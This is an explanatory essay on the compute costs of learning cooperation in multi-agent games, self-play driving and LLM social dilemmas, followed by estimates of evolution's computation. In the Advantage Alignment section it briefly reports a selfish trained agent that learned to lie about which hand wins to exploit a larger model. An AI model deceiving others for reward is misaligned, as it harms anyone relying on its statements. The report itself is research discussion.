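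The top entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. Some lower-scoring entries did better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading teams may have gained much of their advantage from scenarios where cooperation offered little benefit. The evidence is limited because some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios and the model predicted the performance of several entries poorly. It still suggests that a higher Melting Pot score should not be taken as a sign of more cooperation without checking which scenarios the points came from.

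Researchers still use Clean Up to test new reward schemes. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives agents a built-in motive to maintain a good reputation. As with guilt, this motive did not emerge from more training. The agents cooperated in much the same way as human players, and cooperation collapsed in both groups when players were anonymous.

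Other recent work looks at how a group divides the work and the apples in Clean Up. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) uses a four-player version in which two players start near the orchard and two near the pollution. These starting positions made an unequal split more likely, and one comparison method produced an agent that mostly cleaned and another that monopolized the apples. The paper's own method, which adjusts the learning updates to balance individual and group interests, gave all four agents similar rewards. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also uses Clean Up to study fairness, with agents that care about others to varying degrees.

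*CoDreamer* (2024), whose agents learn a model of the game and communicate with one another, beat independently trained PPO agents on a set of four games that included two versions of Collaborative Cooking. The agents shared one reward and did not play with Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners, so the result doesn't show whether they could cooperate with agents they had not trained with.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model writes Clean Up policies as code. Its instructions describe the river, the orchard and the cleaning beam, and identify the game as a social dilemma. Melting Pot's agents had to discover all of this from pixels and rewards, and the selfish ones never got the river clean. Because of the language model's head start, the training budgets can't be compared directly, as was also the case with the foundation models that played hide-and-seek.

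## What lowers the cost of cooperative behavior

The compute for a training run depends on the number of agent steps and the arithmetic each step takes, while its price and duration also depend on how fast the game runs. Researchers have found ways to use fewer steps, do less arithmetic per step, and run the game faster, but improving one of these often leaves the others unchanged or makes them worse.

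### Running the game on the GPU

Most of the experiments described so far ran their games on CPUs and trained their networks on GPUs or TPUs. JAX, a Google library that compiles Python code for GPUs and TPUs, lets researchers run the games on those chips too, so one chip can simulate thousands of copies of a game at once.

*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) rewrote several popular multi-agent games in JAX so that they can run on a GPU. The original version of Overcooked, the game that Melting Pot's Collaborative Cooking is based on, runs about 1,900 steps per second. The new version runs 17 million across 10,000 simultaneous copies. The speed comes from running many copies at once. In a simple game of moving particles, a single copy of the new version ran 15 times slower than the original.

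These speeds are for agents that act at random, so they exclude the neural network's computation. A complete PPO training run was 14 times faster in the particle games and 31 times faster in a simplified StarCraft battle. The paper's largest speedup, 12,500 times, is for the time per run when one GPU trains many agents in parallel, compared with one conventional run. This helps researchers who repeat an experiment with many random seeds, but the speedup doesn't apply to a single run.

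*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did the same for nine social dilemmas, most of them adapted from Melting Pot 2.0. A billion steps of Coins took less than 3 hours on one A100 GPU and 14 CPU cores. The same number of steps on the original version took about 150 hours with RLlib and 1,300 with another library. Clean Up ran roughly 50 to 140 times faster than before.

The number of steps did not change, and neither did the arithmetic a given network needs for each step. At its top speed of 3.4 million steps per second, the simulator could run a billion steps of Coins in about five minutes. Nearly all of the 3 hours must therefore go to the neural networks and the rest of the training program, so an even faster simulator would save very little time. Simpler observations may also explain some of the saving, since these agents receive a grid of numbers instead of an image.

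Selfish agents that learned with PPO and did not have to interpret images still collected nothing in Clean Up, so Melting Pot's selfish agents probably didn't fail because of their particular algorithms or the difficulty of learning from pixels.

Guo and colleagues also let agents exchange part of their rewards. The exchange ratio is how much an agent values a reward that goes to another player, compared with the same reward for itself. It is 0 for selfish agents and 1 for agents that share everything equally. The table gives the average return at each ratio:

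| Game | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Shared orchard, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |

Changing the ratio takes no extra compute, and in Clean Up a ratio of 0.25 was enough to start cooperation. The best ratio there was 0.5, although results at that ratio varied widely between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward helps agents recognize which of their own actions led to reward. OpenAI Five started with a low team spirit for the same reason. In the open orchard, however, the agents did best with full sharing.

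Faster simulators also make it practical to test whether selfish agents would learn to clean if they trained a hundred times longer. At the speed measured for the faster Coins simulator, 10¹¹ steps would take about 12 days on one GPU, compared with 1.7 years at RLlib's speed on the original Coins. Clean Up would take longer than Coins because it has more players and a slower simulator.

### A trillion steps of driving

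*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment of this kind, in which Apple researchers trained simulated drivers in a simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 worlds at once on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs. Each world has up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and one network controls them all.

The machine simulates and learns from 4.4 billion state transitions an hour, which the paper equates to 42 years of driving, so each transition is one agent step covering about 0.3 seconds of one driver's time. A full run takes over a trillion transitions, nearly three times as many agent steps as hide-and-seek needed for box surfing, and finishes in under 10 days. At the reported price of less than $5 per million kilometers, the full 1.6 billion kilometers would cost less than $8,000.

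The paper's main text gives no FLOP total, but its speeds limit what the total can be:

- Choosing 4.4 billion actions takes about 10 minutes of each hour, at 7.4 million actions per second.
- In the other 50 minutes, the machine can train on at most 6.1 billion steps, at eight batches of 256,000 per second. The sample reuse is therefore at most 1.4.
- With 6 million parameters, a trillion steps then take at most 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the parameter rule.

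That figure is probably too low because this network also reuses weights, applying them to every nearby vehicle and road point. An estimate from hardware time, assuming 30% utilization, gives 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the A100s used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if they used their faster mode. Gigaflow's compute was therefore probably similar to the estimate for box surfing.

A fast simulator and a small network helped reduce the compute needed per step. The training program also skipped up to 80% of the recorded steps, mostly uneventful driving whose outcome the critic had already predicted well. This reduced the compute used for learning per step, but the machine still had to simulate every step. Training took a very large number of steps, and the drivers needed many of them to learn to merge.

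To follow this skill, the researchers blocked all but one lane of a highway at different points in training:

| Agent steps (reported) | Machine time (worked out) | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.4 minutes | Left their lanes and crashed |
| 10⁹ | 14 minutes | Avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through |
| 5 × 10⁹ | 1.1 hours | Began to merge, though the leftmost lane usually failed |
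| 10¹⁰ | 2.3 hours | Sometimes merged from the left lane |
| 10¹¹ | 23 hours | All merged reliably |

A harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to join without traffic lights, took 10¹² steps. During training, the drivers also learned zipper merges, in which cars from two lanes take turns, and cleared occasional gridlocks.

Each driver's reward depended on reaching its own goal, avoiding collisions and following traffic rules, with nothing added for helping another driver. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that driving is probably not zero-sum, unlike most games in which self-play has succeeded. A crash is bad for both drivers, so a selfish driver has a reason to let another car in. An agent that refuses to clean the river in Clean Up faces no such immediate penalty. The merging is good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that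 self-play would produce cooperation in a social dilemma.

All the drivers used the same network in the merging test and in a long simulation where vehicles averaged 3 million kilometers between incidents. But the network also did well in three outside benchmarks, where other programs or recordings controlled the rest of the traffic. In one of them it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that five were both avoidable and its fault.

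More steps alone may not produce this ability to drive among strangers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes driving agents trained by self-play for 10¹¹ agent steps. Their collision rate among other self-play agents differed from their rate among cars that followed a standard set of driving rules, and longer training did not close the gap. The paper credits Gigaflow's better results to its variety of drivers. Each had different reward weights, so some were cautious and others were willing to run red lights, and none could see another's weights.

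*SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may also behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to match Gigaflow's performance using PufferDrive, an open software library. The attempt fell short, but it wasn't an exact replication because it involved major changes to the training process.

Low compute use also depends on a small network. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a fast simulator that produces camera images, but finds that running and training large driving models takes too much compute for direct self-play. It instead uses a form of imitation learning that needs far fewer samples.

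### Practicing in a learned model

Agents can also learn more from each step of the game. *CoDreamer* trains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and the agents practice on its predictions for up to 15 steps at a time without running the game. Nearby agents also exchange information, both when they predict and when they act. *CoDreamer* trained agents for 500,000 steps on each of four Melting Pot games, compared with a billion in the original Melting Pot experiments.

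The PPO agents that CoDreamer beat never scored above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows that PPO learns very little from images in 500,000 steps. The comparison included no agents trained for a billion steps, so it doesn't show whether CoDreamer can match them. The PPO agents may also have had unsuitable settings. They trained on each batch 30 times to make up for the small amount of data, but in Dota 2, using each sample only about six times left PPO agents barely able to play.

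The scale is also a problem because a score of 1 means only the best result any run in the study achieved on that game. The highest return was 2,514 in one Collaborative Cooking kitchen and 49 in the "forced" kitchen, where neither player can finish a dish alone, but both count as 1. The paper also reports that CoDreamer scored close to 1 in 25% of its runs. It had four runs on each of four games, so having the best run on every game would be enough to produce that figure.

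Communication accounts for only part of the improvement. Agents with a world model but no communication also clearly beat PPO. Adding communication to the world model alone did nearly as well as the full method.

The number of environment steps fell by a factor of 2,000, but total compute may not have fallen. The world model has 22 million parameters, and each update trains it on 1,024 recorded steps. By the parameter rule, that takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, not counting practice on its predictions. After 130,000 to 210,000 updates, or one for every two to four environment steps, training the world model alone would have taken as much compute as a billion-step Melting Pot run with two players. The paper doesn't report the number of updates, so the totals can't be compared. The method is most useful when each step is slow or expensive to collect, as with physical robots.

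### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how performance improves with compute, network size or data. They can help researchers avoid training a network that is too large or too small for their compute budget, but they don't reduce the compute that any step requires.

The clearest results for games with more than one player come from AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns two-player zero-sum board games by self-play. In 2021, Jones trained AlphaZero agents on the board game Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes Jones's main result: an agent's Elo rating, the measure used to rank chess players, rose with the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on boards of different sizes. Agents could also make up for less training by using more compute during play, at a predictable rate.

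Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. They express it in terms of playing strength, γ, where the chance that agent A beats agent B is:

**γ of A ÷ (γ of A + γ of B)**

Elo is proportional to the logarithm of an agent's strength, γ, so if Elo rises by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute, γ grows as a power of compute. For example, if ten times the compute doubles γ, the new agent wins two games in three against the old one, and another tenfold increase produces an agent that beats the new one at the same rate.

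Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks played better than smaller ones after training on the same amount of data. A larger network can therefore reduce the number of games needed, but each training step takes more computation. Their formula for the best network size at each compute budget balances the number of games against the computation per step.

Both studies measure winning in zero-sum games, so neither can measure cooperation. In a social dilemma, the natural measure would be the group's total reward. The selfish agents in Melting Pot's open orchard showed that this total need not rise with compute. Gigaflow's merging test is closer to a scaling study of coordination because it tracks one skill across a thousandfold range of training steps. But it covers a single policy and gives no formula for predicting the result at other budgets.

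### Starting from a language model

A pretrained language model can already follow written rules and has learned many human social norms. Agents that start from one need far fewer games than those that start from random weights, but each decision takes much more compute.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player social dilemmas, with ten rounds per game. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the choices labeled A and B, so that the models wouldn't recognize it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls, and each player knew what the items were worth to the other.

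The third, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other player values each at 1. Both players send a message, then each proposes how many of the ten coins to keep. The pair earns most if both are honest and the coins always go to the player who values them more.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and left the original weights frozen. Learning then takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 6, because the program doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. The researchers also avoided training a critic by comparing each game with others that began from the same random seed.

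A training run took about 6 hours on one H100 GPU for the Prisoner's Dilemma, 12 hours for dividing items and 48 hours for Trust-and-Split. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilization, the three runs used about 0.6, 1.3 and 5.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The true totals may be lower, since utilization is often lower while a model is generating text.

The training chart for Trust-and-Split goes up to about 1,400 updates. At 64 games per update, that is roughly 90,000 games, or 900,000 rounds. By this estimate, the run used about one round for every thousand steps in Melting Pot, but hundreds of times more compute than a Clean Up run.

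#### Cooperation lost and regained

Training each model on its own reward made it greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than purely greedy players and then drifted toward defecting. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then requested all the coins. This happened with models from several developers. Pretraining had supplied some cooperation without extra compute, and ordinary reinforcement learning removed it.

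The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a positive advantage for the agent itself. The new method adds a second term:

**credit for an action = own advantage + β × γ × partner's advantage × recent own advantages**

Here γ is a discount factor, not playing strength. It gives less weight to older rounds, and β scales the new term. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Suppose an action has an advantage of −0.2 for the agent and 1 for its partner. If the agent's own advantage in the previous round was 1, the discount reduces it to 0.9, and the action's credit is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = +0.2, so training reinforces the generous action. If the agent's previous advantage was −1, the credit is −0.6, and training discourages the action.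 The agent learns to help its partner after good rounds but not after bad ones.

These are the average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Training method | With the same kind of agent | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

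Agents trained on the sum of both rewards earned the most joint reward but were easy to exploit, like the shared-reward agents in some Melting Pot scenarios. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned less joint reward but were much harder to exploit. Their training took the same GPU time as ordinary training, so the improvement came from the learning rule, not a larger budget. However, they took more than their share against partners that always cooperated (44.9 to 37.1).

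The researchers also froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new selfish agent to earn as much as possible against it. The new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned the most. After about 50 updates, the same kind of selfish agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The agent sometimes lied about which hand wins in rock-paper-scissors, and the larger model accepted the lie.

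Training against older copies also helped. Half of the games used a stored earlier version as the opponent, as in AlphaStar's league, but each stored opponent needed only its own small adapter. When the researchers removed these opponents, the agents that divided items fell back to greedy play. Even with older opponents, every run became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term.

The method is not yet reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which raises the average compute per successful run from 48 to 64 GPU-hours. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. The experiments also had only two players at a time, so they don't test the problem in Clean Up, where one free rider can go undetected among several cooperators.

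Telling an untrained model to cooperate first and then copy its partner's last move takes much less compute than training. This produced similar behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

#### The cost of pretraining

The paper's GPU-hours exclude the compute used to pretrain the original model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each trillion tokens of pretraining takes about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP (6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10¹²), and developers now commonly use several trillion. One trillion tokens would take about 800 times as much compute as the 48-hour run, so all eight Trust-and-Split runs together would add about 1% to that pretraining compute.

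Researchers who download a free pretrained model don't have to spend the compute that trained it, and many projects can use the same model. A fair comparison with agents that started from random weights would still have to count some of that compute, as with the foundation models that played hide-and-seek. Nobody knows how much to count, because the same training also taught the model much that is unrelated to cooperation.

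## Estimates of the compute evolution used

Natural selection also produced cooperation in people and other animals, and several researchers have estimated how much computation evolution used. They add up the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history, in FLOP, and use the total as a benchmark for AI training, called the evolution anchor. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the best-known estimate, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This total includes everything animals' brains did, so it isn't an estimate of the compute needed for cooperation.

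### Worms, seconds and FLOP

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

1. **Time.** The first nervous systems probably appeared around 600 million years ago, when animals split off from other complex life. Cotra rounds this to 10¹⁶ seconds (it is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶).
2. **Animals.** About 10²¹ were alive at any moment. This is the middle of an estimate for nematodes, a group of tiny worms that number between 10²⁰ and 10²² today.
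3. **Computation per animal.** Each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second. The most-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so this allows a little over one operation per synapse per second.

Together the animals perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds. AlphaStar's entire training run used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what the animals perform in a fiftieth of a second.

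Cotra chose a worm as the average ancestor because small animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now, while large brains are recent and rare. Today's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there were no people for almost all of the 600 million years.

Cotra built the anchor to help forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI (the TAI of the title), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six guesses at the compute this would take with 2020 methods, each based on a different biological quantity, and combined them in a weighted average. The lowest guess starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest is the evolution anchor.

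Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, the same weight she gave the possibility that none of the six anchors would be enough. She gave the largest weight, 30%, to a guess with a median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, based on the size of the brain and the way training data grows with network size. She also says she spent the least time on the evolution anchor.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that the Bio Anchors forecast's central date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was about 200%. The evolution anchor contributed little to the error, since keeping only the middle, brain-based guess barely changes the forecast.

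### Counting energy instead of neurons

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) describes another way to estimate evolution's compute. The calculation, by Ege Erdil, treats the whole Earth as a computer with a fixed supply of energy from sunlight. It uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information.

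Erdil takes Earth's energy supply as 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At a temperature of 3 kelvin, close to that of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules, so this energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits a year. He then reduces the figure in four steps:

- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit.
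- Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of the energy went into evolution.
- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which raises the minimum energy a hundredfold.

This leaves roughly 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. (The Astral Codex Ten article gives 10⁴⁵ as Cotra's own figure, which may be a confusion with this one.)

Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of a human being instead of the physical limit. Their caloric method divides the brain's FLOP per second by the energy the whole body uses per second, and their brain-energy method divides it by the energy the brain alone uses per second. Both methods give a figure in FLOP per joule, which they apply to Earth's energy. They argue that this gives an upper bound, because the average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule used by a person. Much of the sunlight is reflected into space or just warms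 the air.

| Method | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 1.8 × 10³⁵ | 1.8 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Brain energy | 1.7 × 10³⁶ | 8.7 × 10³⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Physical limit | 6.2 × 10³⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁴¹ | 6.2 × 10⁴⁶ |

The main results are the first two upper bounds, rounded to 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both a little below Cotra's total. Ahuja and Schmidt describe them as four to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the physical-limit method. The gap is about four orders of magnitude for Erdil's figure of 10⁴⁵, but six or more for Ahuja and Schmidt's own upper bound of 6.2 × 10⁴⁶.

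These two bounds are hard to reproduce from the description of the method. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At Erdil's figure, a billion years of Earth's energy is 4 × 10³³ joules, which would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the published 6 × 10⁴⁰. The calculation must count only a tiny share of the energy or assume a much less capable brain, but the inputs are in a separate spreadsheet, not in the text.

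Energy doesn't rule out Cotra's figure. By the same arithmetic, 10⁴¹ FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain would take about one two-millionth of Earth's energy over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt spent two months part-time on their project and posted it as an unpolished draft, so it is better read as a second rough estimate than as a correction to Cotra's.

### The inputs that move the answer

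The length of time hardly affects the estimate, since 600 million and a billion years differ by less than a factor of two. Uncertainty about the number of nematodes could shift Cotra's total by a factor of ten in either direction. The largest uncertainty is how much computation to assign to a nerve cell.

In an earlier estimate, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) count neurons in insects instead of worms. They assign each of the 10¹⁹ insects the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, and multiply by ten to cover other animals, giving 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second in a very simple model and 1.2 million in a realistic electrical model. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than the electrical model, while models that treat groups of neurons together could need as little as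 1 FLOP per second for each neuron.

Over a billion years, these inputs give 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The difference of ten orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of neuron model. Shulman and Bostrom's published range, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, is the FLOP per second that a computer would need to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, so it isn't comparable with Cotra's total. Its lower end looks a thousand times too low, since their own inputs give 10³⁴.

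For human brains, Cotra relies on work by Joseph Carlsmith, summarized in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. The method he trusts most counts signals between neurons:

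- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
- Modeling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP.

The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Carlsmith thinks that learning and the brain's other signaling probably fit within that range. He also scaled up from the retina, which gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with a simple account of what the retina does and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ with neural networks that imitate its cells.

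Carlsmith asks how much compute would be enough to match the brain, not how much the brain "really" performs. He compares this to estimating that 100,000 bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, even though the bridge contains no bricks. The same caution applies to the evolution anchor, since worms don't perform floating-point operations either.

### A world for the animals to live in

Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so rerunning evolution would require simulating animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Similarly, training the Go program AlphaGo requires keeping track of the board as well as running the network. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that Cotra's total leaves out the surroundings and could be too low by many orders of magnitude. He doesn't settle on how much compute they would need, but his examples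 range from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a planet with an atmosphere as detailed as those in weather simulations.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for one Minecraft world throughout evolutionary time would add 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running the hardware for an atmosphere simulation would add at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible next to the 10⁴¹ FLOP for the brains. But one Minecraft world is very little for 10²¹ animals to share. If each animal had its own, the worlds would take 50 million times as much compute as the brains, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

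A middle case uses as much compute to simulate the world as to simulate the brains, which would only double Cotra's total. The world's share would be 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or about 2 × 10¹² for every 10-by-10-meter square of Earth's surface, enough for four machines running Minecraft. That might provide enough detail for animals the size of people, but probably not for worms that live between grains of soil.

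The objection therefore depends on how detailed the world has to be, and nobody has a good way to find out. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve, but made little progress.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a forum post, questions why neurons should be counted at all. It argues that natural selection changes DNA and acts on whole organisms, so events in the gut or the surrounding soil matter as much as events in the brain. The post instead counts one operation per second for every atom, multiplying 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and 10¹⁶ seconds. It gives the total as 10⁷⁰, but the product is 10⁶⁰. The post gives no basis for the factor of 10⁶, and simulating interacting atoms would take far more than one operation per atom per second.

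Copying nature this closely is probably unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would be more efficient than a realistic one, and Cotra expects an environment to take substantially less compute than the agents in it. The Dota 2 experiment supports Cotra's expectation to some extent, since running the games added only about a sixth to the compute of OpenAI Five's rerun. But people had already designed that game, so nobody had to work out which parts of a world the agents would need.

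Whether the objection succeeds also depends on how the anchor is used. An estimate of the compute needed to rerun evolution has to include the environment. For comparison with training budgets, counting only brain activity is fairer, because the FLOP totals for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also exclude the compute used to run the game.

### A search that wasn't looking for intelligence

Evolution favors whatever helps an organism leave descendants, and most of that has little to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which evolution is inefficient from an engineer's point of view. Much selection acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that are also evolving. Mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. A better brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so it may not be an advantage where most animals die young.

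Cotra adds that population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of ability, because a capable animal can die by accident. DeepMind's population-based training, a small artificial analogue of natural selection, avoided both problems by using only 30 agents and having them play many games between comparisons.

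An engineer who avoided this waste could get the same result with much less compute, but nobody knows how much less. Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders of magnitude would reduce 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶, still far more than any of the game-playing budgets. Saving 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶, about the budget of one Melting Pot agent.

The success of existing AI systems suggests that the savings are real. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much compute as evolution used in two seconds by Cotra's count. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that if compute alone determined ability, such a system should be no more capable than a nematode. Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique they summarize, would cut the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary search is inefficient.

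Cotra agreed that researchers could improve on evolution but left her estimate at 10⁴¹. She reasoned that it might be too low for other reasons. For example, simulating the DNA of early animals could take more compute than simulating their few neurons. Jennifer Lin, another critic, notes that evolution also covered a much wider range of brain designs than researchers do with current neural networks. If the right design lies outside the range researchers search, searching that range more efficiently won't find it.

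### Planets where nobody is asking

Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in a billion planets like Earth. Any intelligent observers would still find that evolution had produced them, because the other planets would have no observers. Earth's 10⁴¹ FLOP would then be the compute used in one very lucky attempt, and a rerun with the same budget would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

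How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two approaches. In the first, people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so the fact that it evolved here is not evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The second approach adds that people should favor theories under which more observers like them exist. This strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, but it does so almost regardless of the evidence, which many people find hard to accept.

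Under the first approach, the best evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once, since observers must find one lineage that led to themselves but need not find similar abilities in others. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses, crows and elephants each evolved memory and tool use independently, which makes it less likely that such abilities took extraordinary luck. This evidence can't rule out luck in what these animals inherited in common, such as neurons, or in the step from a crow's abilities to a person's.

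*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online discussion, tries to quantify the correction. One reply is that running many attempts in parallel and keeping the best is much less useful than running one attempt for longer. The discussion then applies a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several unlikely steps in sequence. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all grows as the nth power of the time available.

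Suppose there are ten steps and the chance of success on a given planet is 1 in 10²⁰. A hundred times as much time multiplies that chance by 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, which makes success about as likely as not, so the compute has to rise by a factor of only 100. With two steps, it would have to rise by a factor of 10¹⁰. The increase therefore depends heavily on the number of steps, which nobody can observe. Ahuja and Schmidt report a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor as high as 10⁴⁷.

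Hanson's model also implies that the unlikely steps should be roughly evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time a planet has left. Watson (2008) puts the remaining era of complex life on Earth at about a billion years. The change from apes to humans took only a few million years, which is much too fast for an unlikely step. If the important part of human intelligence developed in that period, the correction may not be needed.

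### The share that went to cooperation

Even an exact count of evolution's compute would be the wrong figure for cooperation alone. Most of Cotra's total comes from worms, and all of it covers seeing, moving, feeding and everything else a nervous system does. There is no obvious way to separate out cooperation's share, because an animal that helps another uses the same eyes, muscles and memory as one that hunts alone.

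Cooperation doesn't require a large brain. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, several hundred thousand times fewer than a person, yet ants cooperate in colonies. But the workers in a colony are usually close relatives, so their situation is more like sharing a team reward than facing a social dilemma.

A narrower calculation counts only the brains of hominins, the human lineage after it separated from the other apes, during the period when their brains grew most. It is arithmetic with assumed inputs, not a published estimate:

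**10⁵ to 10⁶ hominins × 2 million years × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 6 × 10³³ to 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP**

Two million years is about 6.3 × 10¹³ seconds. The brain figure comes from Carlsmith. The population range and the time span are assumptions, though the range is consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's statement that there were fewer than 10⁷ humans before agriculture. With a population of 10⁷, the total would be 6 × 10³⁵.

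The estimate depends more on the figure for brain compute than on population size. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the result runs from 6 × 10³¹ to 6 × 10³⁶. The calculation also assumes that every hominin had a modern brain, although the earliest had brains only about half as large, and it counts all of the brain's activity, including vision and movement.

This estimate's biggest assumption is that evolution before the two million years took no compute. The first hominins it counts already had eyes, hands, memory and the social life of apes, which earlier evolution had produced. Leaving that out is like counting the compute used to fine-tune a language model and ignoring its pretraining. The estimate also includes no compute for the environment. The problem of lucky planets is less serious here, at least under Hanson's model, because the period is too short to contain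 an unlikely step.

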